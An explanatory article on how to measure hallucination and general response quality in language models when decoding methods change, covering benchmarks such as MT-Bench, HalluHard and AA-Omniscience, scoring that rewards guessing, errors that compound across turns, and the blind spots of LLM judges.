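# Reducing hallucination in language models without lowering response quality: how to judge both, and what decoding can do

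## What hallucination, response quality and decoding mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write answers one small piece at a time. Some answers contain false statements that sound confident, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers can reduce hallucinations by training the model further or giving it documents to consult. They can also do so with less work by leaving the model unchanged and altering its decoding, the procedure that turns the probabilities into text. Such a change is hard to judge because it can remove false statements while making the answers less informative or harder to read.

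Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One model answers, "The canal opened in November 1867. Ferdinand de Lesseps's company dug it between Port Said and Suez, and ships bound from Europe to India no longer had to sail round Africa." Another answers, "It opened in November 1869." The short answer is right. The long one makes roughly four claims, or statements that someone could check separately, and only the date is false. A reader who doesn't know the date will probably prefer the long answer, since it also explains who built the canal and why it mattered.

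If each answer gets a single mark out of ten that rewards detail, the long answer might get 8 and the short one 6, but the 8 doesn't reveal the false date. If the marker deducts two points for the date, both answers get 6, and the mark no longer distinguishes a detailed answer with an error from a bare answer without one. Telling them apart requires separate scores for hallucination and general quality. General quality is how good the answer is overall to a reader, including its helpfulness, relevance, depth and style.

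### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that an answer presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Studies share the word but differ in what they check the statement against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. The sense of "false about the world" came later, as models grew more capable. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher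 on open questions might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state which sources they treat as true, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Factuality is whether an answer agrees with the world, and faithfulness is whether it agrees with a text supplied to the model. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of an unfaithful summary, which places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is unfaithful even though it is factually correct.

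Bang and colleagues would go further and use the word "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the supplied text or with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. That is now false, but it matches the training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. The distinction makes sense because no decoding method can supply a fact that was never in the training data. But it is hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. The Tokyo answer still counts as an error for anyone who has to decide whether users will read fewer false statements.

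Reasoning errors are better left out of the definition of hallucination. Huang and colleagues count as a hallucination a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes x = 3. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, instead defines a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact and calls any other incorrect output an error. That definition suits a test of decoding, because a method meant to suppress false facts should not be judged by its effect on algebra. The distinction is not always clear. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. They treat this as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, but it could equally be called a counting error.

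A model abstains when it declines to answer or admits that it does not know. *HalluScore* marks a cautious answer as no hallucination, which seems right, but it makes a perfect score easy to get, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Scoring by accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because it treats abstaining as no better than answering wrongly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy slightly favours OpenAI's o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

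A hallucination rate should be reported with the total it is calculated from and the share of questions that got an answer, because the same responses can look better or worse depending on the total. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the key reference missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Without the reference, the models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the prompts. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all prompts, from 38.5% to 34.5%, but rose from 39.1% to 52.0% as a share of the answers the models attempted.

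Models mostly do not mark their guesses. In that study, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Where a hedge does appear, the count should reflect it. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true" when extracting claims from an answer.

### From probabilities to text

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the next position in a text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the position after that. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

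P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and two settings adjust the draw. Temperature, t, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p, drops the rest and rescales. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling.

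In this example, a model has written "The Suez Canal opened in". For simplicity, each year is one token and only four years are possible. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and the others are calculated from them.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.7 (at temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 (true) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
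| 1867 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 1859 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1870 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 |

Plain sampling produces a false year half the time. A temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 28%, top-p to 33%, and greedy decoding to zero. These results depend on the true year being the model's most probable one, because none of these settings adds knowledge. If the probabilities of 1869 and 1867 were swapped, greedy decoding would produce the false year every time, and a temperature of 0.5 would cut the chance of the true year from 25% to 18%.

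For some facts, even the model's most probable answer is unreliable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The spread suggests that no single date had a high probability. Greedy decoding would probably have returned the same date each time, but that date would have been no more reliable. Their theory predicts such errors after a model's initial training on a large body of text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

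Even so, changing how a model decodes is attractive because it needs no retraining, and an operator can switch a method on for one kind of request and off for another. The main requirement is access to the model's sampling settings or token probabilities. The model-access service OpenRouter notes that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature and top-p, and in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers report an error when they try to set the temperature. Access can be limited even for openly published models when someone else hosts them. The cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call. Methods that change the probabilities themselves are therefore mainly for people who run the model on their own machines.

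The drawback is that decoding acts on every token, while only a few tokens in the long Suez answer carry the date. A rule that changes the odds at every position also affects the choice between "dug" and "built", and where the answer stops. Each altered token then becomes part of the context for all later ones. Holtzman and colleagues showed how badly decoding can go wrong with GPT-2, a small model by present standards. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation by keeping several candidates in play, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities produced gibberish about cattle. Current assistants fail less obviously, and any loss of quality may be so slight that only a systematic comparison will find it.

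### Judges and MT-Bench

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most such comparisons use a judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the usual forms. The judge can pick the better of two answers or grade one answer on a scale, and in either case it may be given a reference answer. To test the judge's verdicts, they collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as judge agreed with the human votes 85% of the time on first-turn answers, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Because the votes record preferences, this agreement is good evidence that the judge predicts what people like, but much weaker evidence that anyone checked the answers for factual errors.

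The same paper introduced MT-Bench, which became the standard test of quality in multi-turn conversations. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. The first turn might ask for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average over all 160 answers. In 2023, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and the base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

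One result in the paper bears directly on the Suez problem. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA-7B further on about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a little good dialogue quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. The model also improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 0.22 to 0.32. They acknowledge that accuracy, relevance and creativity are "all combined into a single metric" in the quality score. Also, only 20 of the 80 MT-Bench questions come from the two knowledge categories, and a false date is less likely to appear in a roleplay or a piece of code.

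*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that the strongest models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Newer benchmarks have kept its method but use longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026), for example, tests whether models keep to a user's constraints over as many as 50 turns, and adopts MT-Bench's judging without reference answers. Research on decoding still uses MT-Bench regularly. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) compares decoding methods on it across temperatures, and the best method averages 7.17, well below the maximum.

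The term "MT-Bench score" no longer refers to a single procedure. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) replaces the grades with win rates against GPT-4o's answers, using a different judge. It also replaces the model's first answer with GPT-4o's before the second turn, to keep errors from compounding. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it excludes cases where a model states a false date in its first answer and builds on it in the second. The summary card for MT-Bench in Bordes, Ross and colleagues' *Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes another procedure, with pairwise comparisons and Elo ratings. Two MT-Bench results are comparable only if they use the same judge model, instructions, criteria and scale, and the judge sees the same reference or evidence, if any.

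This suggests that someone testing a decoding method should first write down what counts as an error, because the judge needs a definition to apply. The next step is to choose a judge before seeing any results and keep it fixed. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that changing only the judge could turn a method's gain into a loss on identical answers. Choosing a decoding method and scoring its answers for both hallucination and quality is worthwhile only after these two steps.

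## Counting hallucinations in conversations of several turns

If a decoding method lowers a model's hallucination rate from 20% to 15%, the model may state more or fewer true facts than before, because the rate is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims, and both numbers can change. In this invented example, a baseline model and two altered versions answer the same questions, and a checker marks each claim true or false.

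| | Claims | False | True | Hallucination rate | Change in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% | – |
| Method A | 800 | 120 | 680 | 15% | −120 |
| Method B | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 15% | +50 |

Method B makes as many claims as the baseline and gets 50 more of them right. Method A reaches the same 15% hallucination rate mostly by having the model say less, which removes 80 false claims but also 120 true ones. Its users read the fewest false claims of the three groups but also learn the least. A medical helpline might accept that tradeoff and a travel site might not, but to judge it they need the number of supported claims as well as the hallucination rate.

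Some tests count whole answers instead of claims and mark an answer as hallucinated if anything in it is false, so long answers look much worse than short ones. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with five has a 23% chance. Halving the length of the answers would therefore nearly halve the share marked as hallucinated, without making the remaining claims any more reliable.

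### Checking an answer claim by claim

Evaluators split an answer into separate claims and check each one. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) credit two earlier tools with making this approach standard. FActScore (2023) measures factual precision, the share of claims in a long text that a source supports. SAFE (2024) checks claims by web search. For each claim, a model writes five Google queries in turn, basing each new query on the results so far, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

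SAFE works well for facts that an encyclopedia would contain. But it reads only search engine snippets, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table deep inside a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Current models also make few errors on easy material. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, for OpenAI's GPT-5 models even without web search, so a decoding method has almost nothing to improve there.

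Precision has the weakness that method A exploits, since a model can raise it by claiming less. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the answer does contain. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, do this for conversations of two to five turns. They collected 801 questions on finance, law and medicine, each with a reference answer, and broke those reference answers into 4,467 required facts. One model splits the tested model's final answer into statements. Another compares each statement with the reference answer, and each required fact with the tested model's answer, and labels every pair as support, contradiction or neither. The precision and recall are then:

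precision = supported statements / all statements in the answer

recall = required facts that the answer supports / all required facts

An F1 score combines the two into a kind of average that stays low if either is low. A hallucination score is calculated in the same way from the contradictions.

One of their experiments shows a real case of method A. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, criticise and revise its own answers. Its hallucination score fell from 3.12% to 2.90%, but its factual F1 score also fell, from 22.05% to 19.84%, and it used 525 tokens for each correct fact instead of 434. When they instead filtered the conversation for relevant material before the model answered, factual F1 rose to 24.10% and the hallucination score rose slightly, to 3.19%. Someone who ranked the two techniques by hallucination score alone would choose self-revision, which gives the user fewer of the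 facts they need.

The hallucination scores in that test are low partly because it counts only statements that contradict the reference answer. If the reference answer to the Suez question gives only the date, a false statement about who paid for the canal neither agrees with it nor contradicts it, so the statement lowers precision but does not count as a hallucination. Scores of about 3% are therefore best read as a lower bound on the share of false statements. The model that assigns the labels is also imperfect, with an F1 score of 83.6% against the majority labels of human annotators on 1,687 pairs.

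### Abstention and the incentive to guess

Short factual questions each have a single right answer, so there is no need to split the answer into claims. The scorer must still decide how to treat a model that declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the test in *AA-Omniscience* around that decision, using difficult questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. They work at Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and keeps the test up to date.

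The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis has a model grade each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. It publishes three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and leaves abstentions at zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out altogether:

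hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' December 2026 results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model gets about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrong. Since 21% of questions did not get a correct answer, its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

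The lowest rates on the same page are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it presumably scores well by declining most of them. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model of that kind, which answers 10 of every 100 questions correctly and 7 incorrectly.

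| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (calculated) | Cautious model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 7 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 83 |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 12% | 7% |
| Incorrect, as a share of those not answered correctly | 57% | 8% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 41% |

The cautious model looks seven times better by the published rate but three times worse by the last row, which is closer to what a user experiences after receiving an answer. The published rate can also rise when a model improves. If a new decoding method let Fable 5.2 correctly answer five of the nine questions it had declined or answered in part, and changed nothing else, the model would still get 12 questions wrong. But the number it failed to answer correctly would fall from 21 to 16, so its hallucination rate would rise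 from 57% to 75%. The rate indicates how willing a model is to guess. For comparing two decoding methods on one model, it is safer to report the share of all questions answered wrongly, along with accuracy.

Many tests report only accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, a guess scores p points on average, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is better than abstaining only when the model is more likely right than wrong. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the average score only when p is above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75%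 likely to be right.

More knowledge will not entirely remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or search ability, so accuracy can never reach 100%. Anyone who tunes a decoding method for the highest accuracy will also tend to choose settings that turn abstentions into guesses, because a correct guess raises accuracy and a wrong one lowers it no more than an abstention does.

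In the launch results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalising wrong answers ranked the models differently than accuracy did. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it guessed less. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero. A net score of 67 is a large advance on that, especially as the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy. However, the company warns against comparing scores across the two versions directly.

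Someone testing a decoding method can run the published part of the question set. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. The tester should use one grading model throughout, because changing graders can shift scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models behind its overall index in August, scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading.

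### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tests for hallucination in conversations where answers are long and later questions build on earlier answers. A single short question leaves out most of what happens in such conversations. The benchmark starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Many concern obscure material. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and one of the coding questions asks for five Scala libraries that use a particular protocol to keep a cluster of computers in sync.

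Each conversation has three turns. After the tested model answers the seed question, another model plays the user: it reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up, then does the same after the next answer. An instruction attached to every question tells the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim, so that the checker has a definite place to look. For the legal, research and medical questions, the checking goes as follows:

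1. A model extracts claims that pair a statement with a cited source. It skips hedges and admissions of uncertainty. The researchers sample five claims from each answer.
2. A model writes search queries and collects five possible sources at a time, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence to decide.
3. The program downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words that bear on the claim.
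4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, gives one verdict on the reference (does the source exist as cited?) and another on the content (does the source support the statement?). If either fails, the claim is a hallucination. Undecided cases go to a model that can search the web for itself.

The separate verdicts catch errors that checking the references alone would miss. In one example, an answer cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, and says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

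The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. A true statement fails if its citation gives the wrong year, and a partly supported statement also fails, so the rate is not the share of statements that are false. This strictness suits lawyers and researchers, who need sources they can use. It also partly explains why HalluHard's rates, which often exceed 50%, are so much higher than the roughly 3% in Chen and colleagues' test.

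Sampling five claims per answer stops long answers from dominating the result. Fan and colleagues argue that it also removes much of the need to measure recall, because a model gains less by making fewer claims. This seems only partly right, because a sample of five claims from each answer would give methods A and B the same 15% and miss the 120 true claims that A lost. The paper's results are easier to interpret where it reports a count. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning before the answer to 25.7% with the most reasoning. Over the same range, the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,267 to 1,477 and the number of different sources cited rose from 647 to 920, so the lower rate did not come from making fewer claims.

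To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content verdicts. The judge agreed with their joint labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts, while SAFE agreed on 94.0% of references and 81.8% of content verdicts. Reading the full text seems to help with judging content, though the six-point gap is only about seven claims, all from one subject. The researchers did not report a similar human check for law or medicine in this comparison.

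For coding, the judge reads the whole answer, because a function call that looks invented on its own may use a function the answer defined a few lines earlier. The judge looks for three faults: installing a package that doesn't exist, importing something a package doesn't contain, and calling a function that doesn't exist or giving it invented arguments. A single fault marks the whole answer as hallucinated. The average across the four subjects therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per answer, so the separate rows for each subject are more useful.

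| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no web search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search greatly reduced hallucination rates for research and medicine, but rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on coding. Search mainly corrected the references. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus 4.5's content failures fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Part of this difference between the models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more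 encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from a search link. A model can lower its rate by choosing sources it can read, which is useful but has little to do with decoding.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. In Fan and colleagues' results, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the average rates of the two models they tried it on.

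### Why errors increase in later turns

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since a model takes the whole conversation as input for each new answer. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared in later ones. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166).

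Some errors do persist, but most wrong references did not reappear, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from repetition. The questions also change over the conversation. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn, which the researchers attribute to the task getting narrower. A conversation that begins with building a program ends with fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. If narrower questions can lower the rate in coding, more specialised follow-ups could raise it in law or medicine, even if the model's earlier errors had no effect on its later answers.

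Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the final question fixed and changing the conversation before it. For 100 finance questions, they replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with correct ones they wrote from sources. The model then answered the final question better than it did after its own earlier answers or with no earlier conversation. An accurate conversation therefore helps, and length alone does not cause the errors.

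They also added errors deliberately. They chose 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone, without contradicting the reference answer, and altered only the turn before the final question. Correct but irrelevant material did some harm, irrelevant errors did more, and errors related to the final question did the most. Every question started with a hallucination score of zero, so the score could only get worse, and the rise alone is weak evidence. The order of the three conditions is better evidence, since all three used the same questions.

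In ordinary conversations, where nobody has planted errors, the link is weaker. The factual score of a model's earlier answers had a correlation of 0.36 with that of its final answer, so the earlier score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the final one. The change from single questions to conversations is also modest for some models. Qwen-2.5-7B's factual F1 score fell from 19.86% to 17.68% and its hallucination score rose from 3.52% to 3.82%, but it used 48% more tokens for each correct fact. Chen and colleagues found that longer conversations mainly cause this wordiness, while errors in the earlier answers do more to cause new errors.

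### Own history or shared history

A comparison of two decoding methods over several turns can let each method continue its own conversation, so that a false date in the first answer is still in the context for the second. This measures what users would get from each method. Alternatively, both methods can continue the same conversation, with the earlier answers fixed in advance. Because both then start from identical text, this isolates the effect of decoding on a single answer.

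An invented example shows how far the results can differ. Suppose the baseline makes an error in 25% of first answers and the new method in 20%. After a correct first answer, their error rates for the second answer are again 25% and 20%. After a wrong one, both rates are 50%.

| Conversation before the second answer | Baseline errors | New method errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method continues its own | 31.25% | 26% | 5.25 points |
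| Both continue the baseline's | 31.25% | 27.5% | 3.75 points |
| Both continue a corrected conversation | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

When both methods continue the baseline's conversation, the new method loses the benefit of its own better first answers, which is 1.5 points here (27.5% versus 26%). The corrected conversation gives a difference close to the one users would see, but it makes both methods look more reliable than they are. It also removes errors that a decoding method might help the model recover from or lead it to repeat. One of the MT-Bench studies in the previous section came close to using a corrected conversation by inserting GPT-4o's first answer before the second turn.

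To decide which method to use, a tester should let each method continue its own conversation. A second run, in which both methods get the same conversation history, is worth doing when the first run shows a difference and the tester wants to know where it comes from. If the difference disappears in the second run, the better method's advantage probably lies in its earlier answers.

The user's questions should be the same for every method being compared. HalluHard doesn't ensure this, because a model writes the follow-ups after reading each conversation, and a method that gives vague first answers may receive easier questions. Chen and colleagues instead fix the whole sequence of questions and let the tested model supply only the answers. This is somewhat less realistic, since a question written in advance can't ask about a surprising statement in the previous answer, but it is the better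 choice for comparing two methods.

Letting each method continue its own conversation also complicates the counting. If a model says in its first answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 and repeats the date in the next two, the count of false claims rises by three, although the model made one mistake. If the user then asks how old the canal was when Egypt nationalised it in 1956, the model may answer 89 years instead of 87, a new false claim derived from the old one. The reader sees all these errors, so they belong in the main count. Reporting the rate for each turn and marking claims that repeat an earlier one lets others see whether a method prevents new errors or only repeats fewer old ones.

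### Choosing questions with enough facts to check

MT-Bench is a poor source of questions for counting hallucinations. Its roleplay questions and most of its writing questions ask for invention, although the travel post about Hawaii names places and customs that someone could check. Answers in reasoning and mathematics can be wrong without making a false claim about the world. Extraction questions supply a text and test faithfulness to it, so they need a separate score. Code may call functions that don't exist, but experience with HalluHard suggests judging it answer by answer. That leaves the two knowledge categories, with 40 answers in total.

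Forty answers are too few to detect the differences that decoding methods are likely to produce. At five claims each, they contain 200 in total. If the baseline gets 20% of them wrong and a new method 15%, the difference is ten false claims. Even if all the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error on that five-point difference would be about seven points, and claims from the same conversation are not independent. A tester can still use MT-Bench to measure general quality but needs a larger set of factual questions to measure hallucination, such as the 801 in Chen and colleagues' test.

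Those questions should concern real but little-known things. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about ones they had made up. Models tended to decline when the work didn't exist and to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess, but too few to make it right. A test that asks only about invented things would therefore miss many of the guesses that a decoding method should prevent.

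## How a general-quality judge can hide factual errors

Accuracy is only one of several factors in an MT-Bench score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answers are mostly true. Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", write a short explanation, and then give one number from 1 to 10. They assign no weights to the six factors and don't tell the judge to check any facts, so a judge can follow the instructions and still give a high score to an answer with a false date.

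The list also favours long answers, since depth and level of detail tend to increase with length. The judge's instructions for comparing two answers include a warning not to let length affect the verdict, but the instructions for grading a single answer, which produce the usual MT-Bench score, omit it.

For questions with a definite solution, such as those in mathematics, Zheng and colleagues wrote stricter instructions. The judge considers only correctness and helpfulness, compares the answer with a reference answer, and must identify and correct any mistakes. But most MT-Bench questions are open-ended and have no reference answer. The judge therefore uses the general instructions for an essay on economic policy, even though the essay could easily contain a false date or figure.

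An invented example shows what those instructions allow. Suppose a judge marked each factor out of ten and averaged the marks.

| Factor | Detailed answer with a false claim | Plain, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 10 |
| Relevance | 9 | 9 |
| Helpfulness | 9 | 8 |
| Depth | 9 | 6 |
| Creativity | 9 | 6 |
| Level of detail | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 8.2 | 7.5 |

The detailed answer would win even with the lowest possible accuracy score, since a 1 would still give it an average of 7.7. If accuracy has weight w and the other five factors share the rest equally, the detailed answer scores 4w + 9(1 − w) and the plain one scores 10w + 7(1 − w). The plain answer wins only if w is above one quarter, but equal weighting gives accuracy a weight of one sixth.

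Real judges generate an explanation and then a score, rather than calculating such an average. Nobody specifies how the explanation should lead to the score, so the example shows only a possible result.

A judge may fail to lower the score for an error because it misses the error, or because it detects the error but gives more weight to the answer's other merits. The false statement may also raise the score because it looks like useful detail. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix, since a judge that misses errors needs something to check the answer against, while one that detects them but gives them too little weight needs different instructions.

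### Errors that the judge misses

The first example in Zheng and colleagues' paper contains an error that GPT-4 did not detect as judge. A user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, and Vicuna-13B answers that they may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. In fact, buying bonds raises their price and lowers interest rates. GPT-4 rated the answer "relevant and accurate" and credited it with three clear examples. The preference for this answer was right, since the other one only repeated a phrase about the money supply, but anyone who read the verdict as a fact check would have come away with the wrong idea of how bond purchases affect interest rates.

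GPT-4 also accepted errors that it could have corrected. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. GPT-4 got this right when it answered the question alone, but when it judged two answers, $115 and $295, it made an arithmetic error and confirmed $295. In a test on ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then shown its solution as a reference.

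Writing its own answer first helps a judge only when that answer is right. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on difficult pairs of answers, one of which was objectively correct. GPT-4o, instructed to write its own answer first, picked the correct answer in the pair only 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Judges are especially likely to accept the mistakes they would make themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them.

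The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In an invented example of overstatement, the judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and the tested model gets 70 right, including 66 that both get right. That leaves 16 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge accepts about 10 wrong answers along with the 66 right ones. The model's measured accuracy is then about 76%, but its true accuracy is 70%.

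This could distort a test of decoding. If a new method corrects a mistake that the model shares with the judge, the judge will mark the old answer right and the new one wrong, so the correction will lower the method's score. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because a judge that reads a full answer may recognise a fact it would not have produced itself. But giving the judge instructions and clear criteria doesn't eliminate the problem. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which judges marked wrong outputs from their own model family as satisfactory at rates of up to 50%.

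Using several judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a specialised grading model, and the median verdict of three language-model judges repeated 82 of them. Some of these could be mistakes in the reference labels, but a panel that agrees with the grading model this often adds little independent checking.

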